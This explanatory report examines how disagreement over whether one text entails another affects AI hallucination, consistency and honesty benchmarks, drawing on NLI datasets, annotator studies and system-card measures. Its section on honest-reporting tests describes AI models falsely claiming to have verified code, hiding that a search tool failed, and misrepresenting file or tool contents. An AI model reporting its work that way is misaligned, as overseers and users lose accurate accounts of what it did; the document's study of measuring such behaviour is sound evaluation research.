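# How disputed entailment judgments affect AI safety evaluations

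## What is an entailment judgment, and why do AI evaluations need one?

An entailment judgment is a decision about whether a person who reads one text would conclude that a second text is true. Tests of AI language models, the systems behind chatbots, depend on this decision more than is apparent from their published scores. A developer may want to know how often a model hallucinates (adds claims that its source material doesn't support), whether its answers contradict one another, or whether it is honest about how it reached them. Scoring a model on any of these involves comparing two texts. A program usually makes the comparison, and its builders check its decisions against those people make. But careful people with the same instructions often decide differently, and some of that disagreement persists when more people judge the same texts.

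*The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from VeriGray, a dataset of machine-written summaries. A news article reports that the golfer Jack Nicklaus in 1963 became the youngest person to wear a green jacket, and that he collected his sixth in 1986. A language model's summary says that Nicklaus won the Masters Tournament six times. Readers who follow golf will accept this because they know that the winner of the Masters receives a green jacket. Other readers may infer from "collected his sixth" that the jackets are a prize, but connecting them to the Masters takes knowledge from outside the article. So one annotator marks the claim as supported by the article, another marks it as not supported, and it is hard to say that either is wrong.

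### What it means for a claim to follow

*The PASCAL Recognising Textual Entailment Challenge* (Dagan, Glickman and Magnini, 2006) gives the usual definition of entailment, written for a competition between programs. A text T entails a hypothesis H if "typically, a human reading T would infer that H is most likely true". Here, T is the source and H is the claim.

This is a looser relation than logical consequence, which requires the claim to be true in every possible circumstance in which the source is true. For example, one of Dagan and colleagues' news items describes a shootout at Guadalajara airport in May 1993 that killed a cardinal. The claim that the cardinal died in 1993 does not strictly follow, because in theory he could have been badly wounded and died of it the next year. Dagan and colleagues still label the claim true, because no ordinary reader would hesitate to accept it.

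Strict logic would also settle the argument about Nicklaus, since club members wear green jackets too and wearing one doesn't prove a victory. But strict logic is too demanding in some cases. Korman, Mack and colleagues (2018) point out in *Defining Textual Entailment* that "There are Algerians in Paris" does not strictly imply "There are Algerians in France", because Paris could come to belong to another country. In other cases strict logic is far too permissive. A source that contradicts itself implies every claim, and a handful of axioms implies every theorem that can be derived from them, however long the proof.

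Korman and colleagues also criticize the looser definition. Someone who reads that John entered a million-ticket raffle will infer that he most likely lost, but the sentence leaves open whether he did. They would instead ask whether a typical reader is *justified* in inferring the claim itself, not just that it is highly probable. They add that the answer depends on which readers one has in mind. For example, "Phil Rudd is from Tauranga" entails "Phil Rudd is from New Zealand" for New Zealanders, and perhaps for few other people.

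That last step fits the green jacket example well. The claim about the Masters follows for people who follow golf but not for the general public. This seems right, but it means an evaluator has to decide who the reader is supposed to be, and few evaluations specify this. Small changes in wording also matter. Under the earlier version of the definition, in PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005), the test was whether the claim "can be inferred" as people would typically interpret it. Someone who follows golf could reasonably say that it can, but it is much less clear whether a typical person *would* infer it. Mu (2022), in *Similarity between Units of Natural Language*, finds little consensus among researchers on how strong an inference has to be or how far it may draw on facts about the world.

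### Three labels, and often only two

Research on natural language inference (NLI), the field that grew out of this work, normally uses three labels. A claim is supported ("entailment" in the field's terms) if the source implies it, contradicted ("contradiction") if the source implies its denial, and unsupported ("neutral") if the source implies neither. Given the article about Nicklaus, "Nicklaus first wore a green jacket in 1970" is contradicted. "Nicklaus won by a single stroke in 1963" is unsupported, even though it is true.

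Many evaluations then merge the last two labels, neutral and contradiction. Wang and colleagues did this in *GLUE* (2018), a collection of language tests for AI systems, labeling both "not_entailment" so that their datasets would match. In *TRUE* (2022), Honovich, Aharoni and colleagues converted eleven datasets to a yes-or-no format because someone who wants to filter out unfaithful text needs a yes or a no. Where a dataset had three labels, they counted supported texts as consistent and all others as inconsistent.

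But the two labels mean different things. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) notes that "not supported" is a strictly weaker finding than "contradicted". Merging the labels also makes disputes more consequential. An annotator who doesn't follow golf can label the Masters claim "neither" when there are three labels, without implying an error, but when there are only two, the same hesitation groups the claim with outright errors. Some measures reduce this effect. *How Correct Is Your Answer?* (Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues, 2026) proposes one that gives the neutral label 30% of the credit it gives to entailment, though that percentage is also a choice.

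### Why matching words is not enough

AI evaluations need entailment judgments because models can word the same answer in different ways. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes grading as deciding whether a response belongs to the question's set of correct answers. Comparing strings of characters works when the set has one member, but in ordinary language the set contains every acceptable paraphrase, and nobody can list them all. In an example from *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), the stored answer is "Federal Bureau of Investigation" and the model replies "the FBI".

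Counting shared words instead of requiring an exact match doesn't help much. "Nicklaus never wore a green jacket in 1963" shares nearly all its words with the article but contradicts it, while "won the Masters" shares almost none even though the article supports it.

Evaluations therefore need a judge of meaning, whose task depends on the evaluation. To check a summary against a document, the judge decides whether the document implies the summary. To check an answer against a reference answer, it often has to decide whether each implies the other, as Yotkova and colleagues do. "Nicklaus won the Masters in 1963" implies "Nicklaus won the Masters", but the second doesn't imply the first, and an answer that omits the year may have omitted what the question was about. To check two answers for consistency, the judge looks for a contradiction between them.

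Many of these decisions are easy. On a set of mathematics problems, Chandak and colleagues gave a small language model the reference answer and asked whether each response matched it. Its verdicts agreed almost perfectly with those of a rule-based checker (0.97 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). Claims like the one about the jacket are harder because the comparison requires a decision that neither text contains.

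### How people and programs make the labels

Several people follow written guidelines to label each pair of texts independently, and the organisers combine their answers into one official label, usually by majority vote. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) describes a dataset built this way. Workers saw a photo caption and wrote one sentence that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For about 57,000 of these pairs, four more people chose a label, and a label became official if at least three of the five people, including the writer, agreed on it.

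All five people agreed on 58% of the pairs, and only 2% failed to reach a majority. The remaining pairs, around 40%, carry an official label that at least one person rejected. In one of them, the caption describes a smiling woman in a costume with an umbrella, and the claim is that a happy woman in a fairy costume holds an umbrella. Three people chose neutral, one chose entailment and one chose contradiction. The official label is neutral, so anyone who uses only the official labels will see no difference between this pair and a unanimous one. Disagreement about the green jacket would be lost in the same way, because the claim would be labeled supported if three of the five panel members followed golf and unsupported if only two did.

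Dagan and colleagues instead discarded disputed pairs. Their two annotators agreed on roughly 80% of the examples, and the organisers dropped the rest. One organiser then removed a further 13% of the original examples that looked controversial. When outside groups later labelled parts of what remained, they matched the official labels 91% to 96% of the time. That agreement is respectable, but it was measured after the organisers had removed the contested third of the examples.

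Automated judges, the programs that make entailment judgments, come in two kinds, and Valjakka and colleagues test both. The first is an NLI model, a network that learns from labelled pairs of the kind just described. For a new pair it outputs a probability for each label, and the evaluator sets a cut-off. In Valjakka and colleagues' strict setting, an answer counts as a hallucination if the probability of entailment falls below 0.5, so a claim at 0.49 is treated the same as one at 0.01. The second kind is a general-purpose language model with a written prompt describing what to check. The prompt largely sets the standard for entailment, and an evaluator can read and change it, whereas an NLI model learns its standard from thousands of past decisions by annotators. Either kind of judge may well have learned what a green jacket means in golf, but the two human annotators disagreed about whether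 to use such knowledge, and the same question applies to automated judges.

### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement, the share of items on which two annotators give the same label, can make their labels look more reliable than they are. Suppose two annotators check the same 100 claims from a summary.

| | Second accepts | Second rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First accepts** | 80 | 10 | 90 |
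| **First rejects** | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| **Total** | 85 | 15 | 100 |

They agree on 85 claims. But both accept nearly everything, and two people who did that at random would agree most of the time as well. Cohen's kappa subtracts this expected agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The first annotator accepts 90% of the claims and the second accepts 85%, so by chance they would both accept 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765 of them and both reject 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.015. Chance agreement is therefore 0.78. Observed agreement is 0.85, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78), or about 0.32. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it equals chance agreement.

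Kappa is low for these annotators partly because most of the claims were sound, which raises the agreement expected by chance. Dagan and colleagues' annotators agreed less often, on 80% of pairs, but still reached a kappa of 0.6 because their examples were split about evenly between true and false, which puts chance agreement near 50%. A kappa value therefore needs to be reported with the label shares. The low kappa in the worked case also reflects real disagreement about which claims to reject. Of the 20 claims that at least one annotator rejected, both rejected only 5. A hallucination rate counts rejected claims, so the first annotator would report a rate of 10% and the second would report 15%.

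Two annotators working for Valjakka and colleagues agreed much more closely, reaching a kappa of 0.81 on 300 answers to factual questions. They were looking for factual errors and could consult outside sources when the reference answer didn't settle the matter, which presumably removed many disputes like the green-jacket one.

### Slips, vague instructions and double readings

Two annotators can disagree because one of them made a mistake. The article about Nicklaus also reports that another golfer, Camilo Villegas, made two of the day's five holes-in-one, and that the five equalled a record from 2002. A summary says Villegas tied the record with his two alone. In an earlier dataset, one of four annotators had marked this as a harmless addition. Ding and colleagues count that label as an error, and rereading the article is enough to see why.

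When the instruction is vague, though, rereading the text won't help. Bowman and colleagues consider two one-line reports of a sinking boat, one placing it in the Pacific and the other in the Atlantic. The reports contradict each other only if they describe the same event, so guidelines have to say whether to assume that they do. If annotators never assume a shared event, contradictions almost vanish from the data. If they always assume one, "Ruth Bader Ginsburg was appointed to the US Supreme Court" contradicts "I had a sandwich for lunch today". Bowman and colleagues largely avoided the problem by tying both sentences of each pair to one photo.

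Sometimes a claim's wording allows two readings. In another VeriGray summary, a chemical plant "was relocated from Xiamen due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The source gives 2007 as the date of the protests but not of the move. It therefore supports the claim if "in 2007" applies to the protests but not if it applies to the relocation, and English grammar permits both. A clearer guideline could specify which reading annotators should prefer, but the sentence would still be ambiguous.

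The green jacket example is hard to place among these, because nobody slipped and the sentence has only one meaning. The instructions are the most obvious possible cause. Bowman and colleagues told their workers to use "only the caption and what you know about the world", which would allow both answers about Nicklaus, since the two annotators know different things. *Introducing TrGLUE and SentiTurca* (2025), a set of Turkish language tests, has a guideline that allows common background knowledge but no new specific details. Golf followers and everyone else could disagree about whether the jacket's meaning is common knowledge and whether it counts as a specific detail. In examples from Dagan and colleagues, annotators could assume that a company has a chief executive, but not that Yahoo bought a firm called Overture for 1.63 billion dollars. The meaning of a green jacket falls somewhere between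 the two. A rule could settle this case, but the same question would arise with the next fact that only some people know. Ding and colleagues gave a separate label to sentences that follow only with the help of outside knowledge.

Jayaweera and Dorr (2025) draw a similar three-way distinction in *From Disagreement to Understanding*. They say that no established method can tell from a set of conflicting labels which cause produced them. Experts can also disagree about the cause. In one news item, Turkey insists that a jet ignored warnings to leave "its airspace", which a summary changes to Syrian airspace. The original annotators all marked the summary's sentence as an unwanted hallucination. Ding and colleagues relabelled it as ambiguous, reasoning that the verdict depends on what "its" refers to.

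## Which honesty, hallucination and consistency measures depend on entailment judgments?

Fifteen of the sixteen measures in the table below need an entailment judgment to produce a score. They differ in who makes the judgment and what the judge has to decide, so a dispute like the one about Nicklaus's green jacket affects their scoring at different points.

### Four grades of dependence

Vectara, an AI company, runs a hallucination leaderboard that relies on a trained classifier. Vectara asks more than 130 language models to summarize articles from sources such as BBC News and Wikipedia, using only the information in them. The classifier, a small model called HHEM that the company trained for the purpose, checks the summaries for hallucinations, and the leaderboard reports the percentage it flags. The table groups HHEM with NLI models because it does the same job, though it doesn't use the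 standard three labels. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) describes the method but not the details of HHEM's training, which are confidential. Outsiders can test HHEM but can't see most of its training labels.

FACTS Grounding, another leaderboard, prompts GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to each judge whether an answer is faithful to its source material, then combines their judgments. Adding judges may not help much. Tamber and colleagues found that a majority vote of three models matched human labels 80.7% of the time on their own test, compared with 79.5% for the best of the three alone.

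Quiz-style tests need a judge to decide whether two answers match. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 uses one such test, AA-Omniscience, to measure factual accuracy. The model answers questions on 41 topics without web access, and a grader marks each answer as correct, incorrect or an abstention, normally by comparing it with a stored answer.

A few measures require no interpretation of the text. Vectara also tracks how often models refuse to write a summary, by counting responses of five words or fewer. This count is reproducible, but it misses longer refusals and wrongly includes sound summaries of five words or fewer.

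Most of the remaining rows come from the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), safety reports that OpenAI publishes with new models. In the first column, "trained" means that a trained classifier makes the judgment, "support" means that a prompted model decides whether a source supports a claim, "match" means that a prompted model compares two answers, and "none" means that the measure has none of these steps.

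| Grade | Measure | Source | Claim | Judge | How labels become a score | Human check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Vectara's leaderboard | Article | Whole summary | HHEM | Share of summaries flagged | 65.8% |
| Trained | AlignScore | Chunks of a document | Summary or single claim | AlignScore model | Alignment score with a cut-off | 58.3% |
| Trained | MiniCheck | Document | Summary or single claim | MiniCheck model | Supported or not | 73.5% |
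| Support | FaithJudge | Article, with labelled summaries of it | Whole summary | Prompted model | Share of summaries flagged | 84.0%, on one dataset |
| Support | FACTS Grounding | Supplied document | Whole answer | Three prompted models | Combined verdicts | 76.6%, GPT-4o alone |
| Support | RAGAS | Retrieved text | Each claim in the answer | Prompted model | Share of claims supported | 73.0%, with GPT-4o |
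| Support | FActScore and LongFact questions, GPT-5 | Web pages | Each claim in the answer | o3 with browsing | Share of claims in error | None reported |
| Support | Errors in ChatGPT traffic, GPT-5 | Web pages | Each claim in the answer | Prompted model with web access | Share of claims in error; share of answers with a major error | 75% raw agreement |
| Support | Coding deception, GPT-6 Astra | Record of the model's work | Its final report | Not named | Share of misleading reports | None reported |
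| Support | Broken search tool, GPT-6 Astra | The model's final message | "Search was unavailable" | Not named | Share of messages that don't admit it | None reported |
| Support | Audit for misleading users, Claude Mythos 5.1 | Files, tool outputs, earlier messages | What the model writes about them | Automated audit | Average rating, up to 10 | None reported |
| Match | SimpleQA | Reference answer | Short answer | Not named | Shares correct and incorrect | None reported |
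| Match | AA-Omniscience | Reference answer | Short answer | Not named | Correct minus incorrect | None reported |
| Match | MASK | The model's stated belief | Its answer under pressure | Not named | Share without a contradiction | None reported |
| Match | Repeated user-flagged errors, GPT-6 Astra | The error a user flagged | New answer | Not named | Share that repeat the error | None reported |
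| None | Refusals on Vectara's leaderboard | – | – | Word count | Share of responses of five words or fewer | Not needed |

In three rows of the table, a trained classifier makes the entailment judgment. In eight, a prompted model judges whether a source supports a claim, and in four, a prompted model compares two answers. Only the refusal count doesn't depend on an entailment judgment. These counts don't describe the field as a whole, because the rows come from one comparison of hallucination detectors and the safety reports of two companies. In six rows, the company doesn't name the judge where it reports the result. Those rows are grouped by the question the judge answers, on the assumption that the judge is a prompted model. "None reported" means that the company's report on the new model doesn't mention a check of the grader against people, though whoever built the benchmark may have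 done one earlier.

Measures from the research literature include the same step. It is unusually explicit in attribution to identified sources (AIS), which Rashkin and colleagues at Google proposed in 2021. Annotators judge whether they would accept a sentence of the form "According to this source, ...", and automated versions of AIS use an NLI model to make that judgment. The wording matters in the Nicklaus example because someone who follows golf will readily agree that he won the Masters six times, but may hesitate over "According to this article, he won the Masters six times" if the article mentions only jackets. Semantic entropy, a consistency measure, groups a model's answers to one question by whether they imply each other.

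### How closely the judges match human labels

The percentages from Tamber and colleagues in the last column are balanced accuracies, which average the share of faulty summaries that the judge flags and the share of sound summaries that it accepts. Random guessing would score 50%. Each figure except FaithJudge's is an average over four datasets of machine-written summaries labelled by people. The best four-dataset average was 77.4%, from GPT-4o prompted to reason before answering. The company reports in the table use no comparable measure.

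The misses behind a figure like 77% include both misreadings by the judge and cases in which the judge gave the same answer as a minority of careful annotators. The average doesn't separate the two, but one of the four datasets gives some indication of how much the second kind matters.

FaithBench contains 75 articles, each with ten summaries by different language models. It selected articles on which automated detectors often disagreed. Annotators labelled a hallucination "unwanted" if the article contradicted it or failed to support it, "benign" if the article didn't mention it but world knowledge supported it, and "questionable" if they couldn't tell. The claim that Nicklaus won the Masters six times would probably count as benign.

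No judge that Tamber and colleagues tested exceeded 68.8% on FaithBench without labelled examples. Their own method, FaithJudge, shows the judge how people labelled the other nine summaries of the same article, and the model that had scored 68.8% then reached 84.0%. The examples may have helped by showing the annotators' standard to a judge that could already read well enough. They may also have given away some of the answers, if different models make the same mistakes about the same article.

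The 84.0% also leaves out 151 of the 750 summaries, or a fifth, because Tamber and colleagues excluded the benign and questionable ones as more ambiguous. Among the rest, FaithJudge flagged 322 of 396 faulty summaries (81%) and accepted 176 of 203 sound ones (87%), which averages to 84%. It flagged 72 of the 151 excluded summaries, almost half. FaithBench had instead counted benign summaries as sound and questionable ones as faulty.

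Researchers who test a judge can exclude summaries whose labels are disputed, but a leaderboard that uses the judge has to count every summary as either hallucinated or not. The published accuracy is therefore measured on clearer summaries than the judge will see on the leaderboard.

Trained classifiers also differ less from prompted judges than they appear to in the table. MiniCheck's developers had too few human labels to train on, so they used GPT-4 to write examples of hallucinations. MiniCheck's standard for what a source supports therefore comes partly from a prompted model, even though the classifier runs without one.

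### Inside a claim-checking pipeline

Several measures divide an answer into claims and check each one, because a single verdict on a long biography would be of little use to a developer. OpenAI did this for GPT-5 with questions from two public test sets, FActScore and LongFact. GPT-5 writes an answer, and another model, o3, lists every factual claim in it that is relevant to the question. An instance of o3 then receives the claims in batches of ten, along with the question and the full answer, searches the web, and marks each claim true, false or unsure. The score is the share of claims in error.

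Splitting an answer into claims already involves entailment judgments. Each claim has to follow from the answer, or the pipeline will attribute to the model something it never wrote. Suppose an answer says that Nicklaus "collected his sixth green jacket in 1986". If the splitter lists the claim "Nicklaus had won the Masters six times by 1986", it has drawn the inference that divided the annotators. The next step checks whether that claim is true, which it is, but not whether the answer made it. The splitter also has to work out what "it" and "that year" refer to, and whether to keep a "probably", since dropping it can turn a cautious sentence into a false claim.

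The splitter also sets the denominator of the score. Suppose a model answers "Nicklaus, an American golfer, first won the Masters in 1964", which gets the year wrong. A splitter could defensibly list two claims (he is an American golfer; he first won the Masters in 1964), for an error rate of 50%, or four (he is American; he is a golfer; he has won the Masters; his first win was in 1964), for an error rate of 25%.

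Tamber and colleagues ran the same classifiers on whole summaries and on individual claims that a language model had extracted from them. Using claims raised HHEM's balanced accuracy from 52.6% to 66.7% on FaithBench but lowered it from 69.4% to 60.9% on a set of meeting summaries. Part of the rise is probably an artefact of how FaithBench was built, since its articles were chosen using disagreements among detectors that included HHEM. That selection doesn't explain the fall, which suggests that splitting a summary into claims can lose context the classifier needs.

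In the next step, retrieval, a search engine ranks pages by relevance rather than entailment, but the judge has to decide when it has found enough evidence. If it stops at a page that names the 1963 winner without giving his age, it labels the true claim that he was the youngest winner up to that time "unsure". It also has to decide whether a page is about the same person or event as the claim, the problem Bowman and colleagues met in their example of two sinking boats.

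The judge then labels each claim true, false or unsure. This is clearly an entailment judgment, with the usual latitude about background knowledge. Sending the full answer along with the claims helps because the judge can see what a badly split claim was supposed to mean. The measure also needs a rule for counting "unsure" claims. If o3 marks 90 of 100 claims true, 4 false and 6 unsure, the error rate is 4% when unsure claims pass and 10% when they count as errors.

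Averaging requires no further judgment, but it can magnify errors in earlier judgments. OpenAI also measures the share of ChatGPT responses with at least one major factual error. On any measure of this type, a small rate of false flags per claim can produce a much larger rate per response. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of sound claims, and the flags fall independently, a flawless answer with 20 claims has a 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%, chance of receiving at least one.

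Human checks may cover only part of such a pipeline. For its test on ChatGPT traffic, OpenAI had people assess claims that the grader had extracted, and they agreed with its judgments on 75% of them. This checks the grader's judgment of each claim, but not whether it extracted the right claims or missed some.

### Tests of honest reporting

In their newest reports, companies put more weight on whether a model describes its own work truthfully. These tests also depend on entailment judgments. A computer can log exactly which commands an agent ran, but a judge still has to decide what the model's message would lead a reader to believe.

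The coding test in the GPT-6 Astra card checks the model's final response for misleading statements, including false reports of completed actions or verification. Suppose the model rereads its code, runs no tests and writes "I've verified the fix". Some programmers would call that false, while others would say that rereading is a weak form of verification. They disagree about what "verified" implies, and therefore about whether the log (the source) entails the message (the claim).

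In the broken-search test, OpenAI gives the model a task that normally requires a web search, disables the search tool, and counts how often the final message fails to acknowledge that search was unavailable. The judge knows about the failure and has to decide whether the message tells the reader about it. "I couldn't access the web" clearly does. "Based on what I know, the museum opens at ten" might do so if the reader notices that the model is relying on memory. At maximum reasoning effort, the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed this test ten times as often as Astra and misrepresented its coding work four times as often.

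OpenAI has kept some of these tests. Its October update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), lists the broken-search test and the test based on user-flagged errors. It also lists a test named Blocker Deception, which appears again in the November *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

Anthropic measures similar behavior in an automated audit of about 4,100 investigations per model, each usually containing many conversations. One rating covers "input hallucination", which means inventing or "materially misrepresenting" the contents of files, tool outputs or earlier messages. A judge has to decide whether the source supports what the model wrote and whether any difference is large enough to matter. Another rating covers important omissions, which means leaving out facts that the user would clearly want to know. Whether an omission counts depends on the user, much as the Masters claim depends on the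 reader.

Scoring rules can magnify the effect of a disputed judgment, even in tests that compare short answers, which seem safer. On AA-Omniscience, a correct answer adds a point, an incorrect answer subtracts one, and an abstention counts as zero. Anthropic reports a net score of 0.57 for Claude Mythos 5.1. A model could reach that score with 70 correct answers, 13 incorrect ones and 17 abstentions in 100 questions. If a stricter grader rejected five of the correct answers, for example because they omitted a first name, the model would have 65 correct answers and 18 incorrect ones. Its net score would fall by 0.10 to 0.47, while its accuracy would fall by 0.05 to 0.65.

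The grader also has to recognise an abstention. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions with short answers, OpenAI found that one of its small models answered 22% of questions correctly and 26% incorrectly, while another answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly. Most of the difference in wrong answers comes from how often each model declined to answer. Borderline cases won't account for a gap this wide, but they might account for a smaller one. A grader could count "I think it was 1963, but I'm not certain" as an answer or as an abstention, depending on whether it judges that the model has committed to the date.

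### The human labels behind the measures

The value of a human check depends on how people carried it out. *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* (Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 64 human evaluations of hallucination from papers published between 2019 and 2024 in the main language technology conferences and journals. Nearly half were evaluations of summaries.

Five of the 64 papers didn't define hallucination. Eighteen didn't provide their annotation guidelines, and only six included examples. Some of the definitions wouldn't have helped much, such as one that told annotators to assign the label "even if there is one stuff that is not correct". Schmidtová and colleagues also found that researchers were generally vague about whether a hallucination has to contradict the source or only lack support from it, and for eleven papers they couldn't tell what annotators were supposed to check the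 text against.

Agreement figures were often missing as well. Twenty evaluations named no agreement metric and 27 reported no result, presumably because seven named a metric but gave no value. Of the 37 that reported agreement, Schmidtová and colleagues classed 20 as high, 15 as medium and 2 as low. These figures may understate how often people disagree about hallucinations, because researchers who found poor agreement may have chosen not to publish it, perhaps expecting reviewers to see it as a sign of careless work. Schmidtová and colleagues argue that low agreement can instead reflect ambiguity in the material, and they ask reviewers not to reject papers for it when the annotators had proper training and checks.

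The survey found one hallucination paper that used a language model as a judge in 2023 and 40 in 2024, while the share of hallucination papers that mention human evaluation fell. One researcher read each paper and recorded what it reported, and two researchers later rechecked all the entries. However, they didn't measure how often two readers would have recorded the same thing, which is the same kind of gap the survey documents in other papers.

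## How often do people disagree about what a sentence implies, and is the disagreement error?

With only two to five annotators, it is hard to tell a mistake from a real difference of opinion. If four people reject a claim and one accepts it, the fifth may have misread the text, or many other readers might accept it too. Several groups of researchers have therefore gone back to the standard entailment datasets and collected dozens of labels for each pair of sentences. People largely agree on most pairs. On a minority, perhaps a fifth, they remain split even with more labels, and carelessness explains only part of the disagreement.

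### Fifty raters and a slider

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, took 100 pairs of short sentences from each of five datasets covering news, photo captions, fiction and telephone calls. Fifty people rated each pair online, using a slider rather than labels to show how likely the claim was, given the source. The slider ran from −50 (definitely false) to 50 (definitely true), though raters didn't see the numbers. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski then dropped raters whose answers bore little relation to anyone else's or who had rated too few pairs, which left 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each. They also rescaled each person's ratings, because some people use the whole slider and others stay near the middle.

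If the disagreement were only noise, the ratings for a pair should scatter around one true value in a single bell curve, narrow for easy pairs and wide for hard ones. If readers fell into two camps, the ratings would have two peaks. To tell these apart, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski set aside ten ratings per pair and fitted two models to the rest, a single bell curve and a mixture that could use several. They then checked which model better predicted the ten ratings they had set aside. A mixture that had only fitted noise would do worse on this check.

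For most pairs the mixture fit a single curve, so readers were close to a consensus. For 20% of pairs it fit a second curve with more than a fifth of the total weight. In one such pair, readers disagreed about whether swatting something has to be forceful. In another, they disagreed about whether "confessed that" implies that what was confessed is true.

The 20% figure is probably a little too high. Slider ratings can cluster at one end of the scale, and two curves may fit such a skewed distribution better than one even if raters roughly agree. But the extra curves did predict new ratings, so they reflect something reproducible.

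### Adding context

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found that raters disagreed more when they had more context. They were testing whether people disagree because isolated sentences leave gaps that each reader fills differently. They took sentences from Wikipedia and made a claim from each by replacing one word with a related one. Raters saw only the two words, the two sentences, or a whole paragraph followed by the claim. The variance of their ratings was 0.34, 0.41 and 0.56, respectively. For example, raters who saw only the words generally agreed that "boating" may or may not involve "picnicking". After reading a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, one group decided that picnicking was ruled out, while a smaller group stayed neutral.

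Longer texts are also more tiring to read, and tired raters answer less consistently. That would raise the variance without creating separate groups of raters, so Pavlick and Kwiatkowski also measured how much better the mixture fit the ratings than a single curve did. This improvement rose from 0.11 for words to 0.21 for sentences, but only to 0.22 for paragraphs. So fatigue could explain much of the rise in variance from sentences to paragraphs. Still, the objection predicts a fall, and neither measure fell.

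*In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) tested a different kind of context, the captioned photo, which can settle things that the caption leaves open. Five people judged each claim in 225 pairs from Bowman and colleagues' caption dataset, all originally labeled neutral, first against the caption and later against the photo. The study measured disagreement by entropy, which is 0 for a unanimous panel, 0.72 for a 4–1 split and 0.97 for a 3–2 split. Average entropy was 0.47 with captions and 0.54 with photos, a difference small enough to be chance. The photo reduced disagreement on 63 pairs and increased it on 85. On another 27, all five people agreed on one label with the caption and on a different label with the photo.

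These pairs don't represent captions in general, because Riedler and colleagues picked them to include many whose label was likely to change with the photo. Even so, the panel was unanimous on 105 of the 225 captions. On a scale of 1 to 6, the annotators rated their confidence at 5.4 on average for unanimous captions and 4.7 for those that split 3–2, so people on both sides of a split were fairly sure of their answers.

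### A hundred labels for the contested pairs

Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, collected 100 labels per pair for a dataset called ChaosNLI. Its 3,113 inference pairs come from Bowman and colleagues' caption dataset (SNLI) and MNLI, a similar dataset with more varied text. Nie and colleagues chose pairs on which only three of the original five annotators had agreed. Such pairs make up about 15% of each development set they drew on, so the disagreement rates in ChaosNLI apply to contested pairs and are weak evidence about text in general.

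When Nie and colleagues collected 100 labels per pair, the majority label changed on 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MNLI pairs they relabeled. The pairs that changed make up 3.8% and 5.1% of the full development sets.

Some of the original splits arose by chance because the panel was small. One caption describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones, and the claim is that she is listening to music. Three of the first five people called this supported, but 93 of the next 100 called it neutral. If a writer meant a claim to be supported but only 7% of readers accept it, at least two of the other four annotators will side with the writer about 3% of the time. In a set of 10,000 pairs, this is bound to happen to some, and selecting 3–2 splits picks them out.

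Other disagreements persisted. Another caption describes a person gliding at sunrise with a huge parachute, and the claim is that the person is falling to safety. The new annotators split evenly between "supported" and "neutral".

Carelessness is unlikely to explain a split like that. Nie and colleagues gave every annotator an entry test of five easy pairs, which about 40% failed, and then a training round. After that, one pair in ten was a hidden check with a near-unanimous answer, and they blocked annotators who did badly on these. Those who stayed got around 92% of the checks right, so even screened annotators go against an obvious answer about one time in twelve. That error rate could account for all the dissent when seven annotators in 100 disagree, but not when fifty do.

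Nie and colleagues also ran the leading NLI models of 2020 on these pairs. Accuracy against the majority label was about 90% on the pairs where people agreed most. Where they agreed least, it was about 50% and sometimes no better than chance. More capable models will have raised the first figure, but the second can rise only so far, because the majority label on a closely divided pair depends partly on who was asked. When a new panel of 100 people labeled a sample of the pairs, its majority matched the first panel's on 94% of the SNLI pairs and 86% of the MNLI pairs.

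Even when five annotators agree on a label, a larger group may not. In a pilot, Nie and colleagues collected 50 labels for each of 100 SNLI pairs on which all five original annotators had agreed. Average entropy was 0.31, where zero would mean full agreement, compared with 0.80 for the contested SNLI pairs.

### Ten causes

Jiang and de Marneffe (2022), in *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, examined 450 of the MNLI pairs in ChaosNLI, and 60 others with no majority label, to work out why people might disagree about them. They identified ten causes in three classes. The table shows how many of the 450 pairs had each cause, and a pair can have more than one.

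| Class | Cause | Source → claim | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Vague or loosely related words | Technological advances come in waves → advances in electronics do | 124 |
| Meaning | Implicature | Some of the most authentic papyrus is sold in one village → authentic papyrus is sold only there | 24 |
| Meaning | Presupposition | "What changed?" → nothing changed | 12 |
| Meaning | Likely but not certain | Sir James nodded at a remark → he agrees with it | 165 |
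| Meaning | Typos and fragments | "profit rather" → our profit has not been good | 22 |
| Guidelines | Same person or event? | Her father was prime minister → her husband was | 75 |
| Guidelines | Which time? | They can't restrict a product's release after it is issued → they can't restrict it | 12 |
| Guidelines | The claim is a question | "How did you get it?" → "How did you get your hands on this object?" | 15 |
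| Annotators | Small additions accepted | 58% of the beds are empty → 58% are empty, said the report | 51 |
| Annotators | Shared wording | They make it sound convincing → they think it sounds convincing | 8 |

Vague words such as "many" cause disagreement because readers set the threshold themselves. In one pair, a speaker complains that a place isn't large enough and that about forty thousand people had squeezed in. Three of the original five annotators said it followed that the place doesn't hold many people, two said this was contradicted, and none chose neutral. Forty thousand is a lot of people in most settings, but perhaps not for a stadium.

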